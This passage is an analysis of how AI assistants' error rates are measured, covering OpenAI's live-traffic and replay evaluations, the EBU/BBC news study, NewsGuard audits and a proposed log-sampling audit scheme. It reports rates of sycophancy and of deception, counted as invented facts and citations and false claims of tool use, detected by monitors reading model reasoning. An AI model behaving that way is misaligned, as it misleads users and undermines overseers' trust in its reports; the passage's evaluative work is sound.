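In the August 2026 tests, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was over 60% lower on the high-stakes questions and about 30% lower on the others. OpenAI says the underlying rates do not reflect how common errors are in production, and it repeats the warning for Astra.

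That is the right way to describe such tests, but they don't give the public an estimate of how often these newer models are wrong in ordinary use. A 60% reduction on flagged conversations cannot be applied to the old average because earlier models had already failed those cases, so a new model would probably do better on some of them even if its average accuracy had not changed.

OpenAI has sampled live answers for other purposes. Before releasing GPT-5, it measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in a random sample of responses from early live tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell by 64%.

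Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured deception in large samples of live traffic. It reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time and GPT-5.1 Thinking 7.7%. Automated monitors that read the models' reasoning labeled the answers. They counted invented facts and citations, false claims about using tools, and overconfidence as deception, but not honest mistakes, so the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers with a factual error could be higher or lower than 1.6%.

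These measurements come closer to an audit than the factuality tests because they use answers that real users received. They still rely on automated labels, and OpenAI reports no margin of error for the sycophancy or deception rates. The results apply to users in the live tests over a short period, and to other users only if the company assigned people to those tests at random.

### Replaying old conversations

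A developer cannot sample a new model's live answers before anyone has used it, so OpenAI replays old conversations. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took de-identified conversations broadly representative of GPT-5.2 Thinking's recent traffic, replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model, and labelled the new answers automatically. It did the same for GPT-5.5. The tests covered disallowed content and deceptive behaviour, but the procedure could also supply answers for an audit of factual accuracy.

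The method has limits that a confidence interval would not show. Users' questions change over time, and the company cannot fully recreate the files, tools and settings of the original conversations. Users might also have asked different follow-up questions if the new model had answered the earlier ones.

OpenAI measured the combined effect of some of these problems by replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5. If replay were perfect, each behaviour should have occurred at the same rate as in the real traffic, apart from chance. The median discrepancy was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 60 cases per 100,000 could correspond to a true rate of 40 or 90, and half of the discrepancies were at least that large. Several were probably too large to be sampling noise. OpenAI also acknowledged that its judge for the fabricated-facts category had low precision.

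Some published results nevertheless look extremely precise. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. A simple random sample would need about 470 million outputs to reach a standard error of 0.0001 percentage points, the last digit reported. The company uses the method mainly to check for large increases in bad behaviour. This is reasonable, but an error factor of 1.5 is too large for certifying that a rate close to a limit meets it.

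### Tests by broadcasters and NewsGuard

Outside organisations cannot sample ChatGPT's logs, so they usually write their own questions. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

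That figure includes answers with problems other than false claims. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%. Having journalists label the answers strengthened the study, because they could check claims about their own countries in 14 languages.

The choice of questions limits what readers can conclude from the percentages. Most of the answers came from a common set of 30 questions. With 22 broadcasters and four assistants, each question would have produced about 88 answers. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, 2,640 answers would be as informative as about 270 independent ones, and the margin of error around 45% would be 6 percentage points instead of 2. Even the wider margin assumes the 30 questions were a random sample of the news questions people ask, which they were not.

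The overall figure of 45% also weights the four assistants similarly, although they have very different numbers of users. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which implies an average of about 35% for the other three if each assistant gave the same number of answers. If Gemini handled a tenth of users' news questions, the figure weighted by use would be about 39%. The study is good evidence that these assistants often mishandled its questions in 2025, but it does not establish that 45% of the news answers people received had a significant problem.

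NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests ten leading chatbots on ten false claims that are circulating online. It puts each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of the 300 answers, compared with 18% a year earlier.

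The audit covers only answers to these prompts, all of which concern a known falsehood. If one user question in 1,000 concerned such a claim, a 35% failure rate on those questions would add only 0.035 percentage points to the share of all answers that were wrong. Prompts from people trying to spread falsehoods are useful for judging misuse, but they should not make up a third of a sample meant to represent ordinary readers.

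About half of the rise from 18% to 35% came from the chatbots answering more often. They declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. When they did answer, they repeated a falsehood 26% of the time in the first audit and 35% in the second. The false claims also changed between the two audits, and the new set may have been harder to recognise.

Because each audit uses only ten claims, one unusually convincing falsehood can affect 30 answers. If answers about the same claim had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error for the 17-point rise would be about 14 points. NewsGuard's audits are still useful for repeatedly testing whether chatbots resist current falsehoods, because a random sample of users' questions would contain too few of those falsehoods to measure this.

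### How outsiders could sample the logs

An outside auditor could avoid these problems by drawing the sample from the provider's own log. The provider would finalize the list of the week's answers and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. The auditor would then publish a random number that determines which answers to check. The provider could not replace bad answers after seeing the selection, and the auditor would not need a copy of the whole log.

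This works only if the list is complete. The auditor could test that by using the assistant under ordinary accounts during the week, then checking that those conversations appear in the list. If 3% of conversations were missing at random, an auditor who held 100 test conversations would have only about a 5% chance of finding them all. The test would be weaker if the provider could recognise the auditor's accounts.

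Privacy is harder to deal with. Random sampling limits how many conversations people need to read. An audit of 600 claims from a log of 100 million conversations would expose at most about one conversation in 170,000. But those conversations could include medical histories or legal disputes, and the users who wrote them may never have agreed to let a stranger read them.

Removing names and other identifying details reduces the intrusion on users' privacy, but it can also make claims impossible to check. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that the notice period in their town is 60 days. If redaction software removes the town's name, the checker cannot look up the rule. This would happen most often with personal questions about law and health, where errors matter most. Auditors should therefore keep the uncheckable claims in the sample as a separate class and report how many there were.

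Checkers could instead read the full conversation in a secure room at the provider's offices. This preserves the context but makes the audit harder to verify, because the auditors cannot take the evidence away or publish it. They could still publish the labels, sampling weights and calculations without the text. Legal agreements and secure access could easily cost more than the checking itself, which takes about 50 hours for 600 claims.

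Auditors can also read only conversations from users who have given permission. OpenAI's replays for GPT-5.6 sampled from such conversations. Suppose 60% of conversations come from users who agree, and 6% of the claims in those conversations are false. If each group's share of claims matches its share of conversations, the overall error rate would be 4.8% if the rate in the other users' conversations were half as high, and 8.4% if it were twice as high.

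As Kawano and colleagues point out, auditors cannot detect such a difference from the labels alone, so they would need some information about the users who refused. If the provider's rules allow automated processing of those users' conversations, an automated judge could score them alongside the opt-in sample, without anyone reading them. Similar scores would make it more plausible that the opt-in sample is representative, though the judge might miss errors that are common in one group and rare in the other.

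Business customers sometimes have better access than outside researchers. A hospital that uses software to summarise consultations may hold both the summaries and the patients' records. Each month, clinicians who already have permission to see the records could check 300 randomly selected summaries against them, which would take 25 hours at five minutes per summary. If they found no serious errors, the hospital could certify that fewer than 1% of that month's summaries had one. The result would not apply to another hospital with different patients, but several hospitals that used the same definitions could combine their results, weighting each by its number of summaries.
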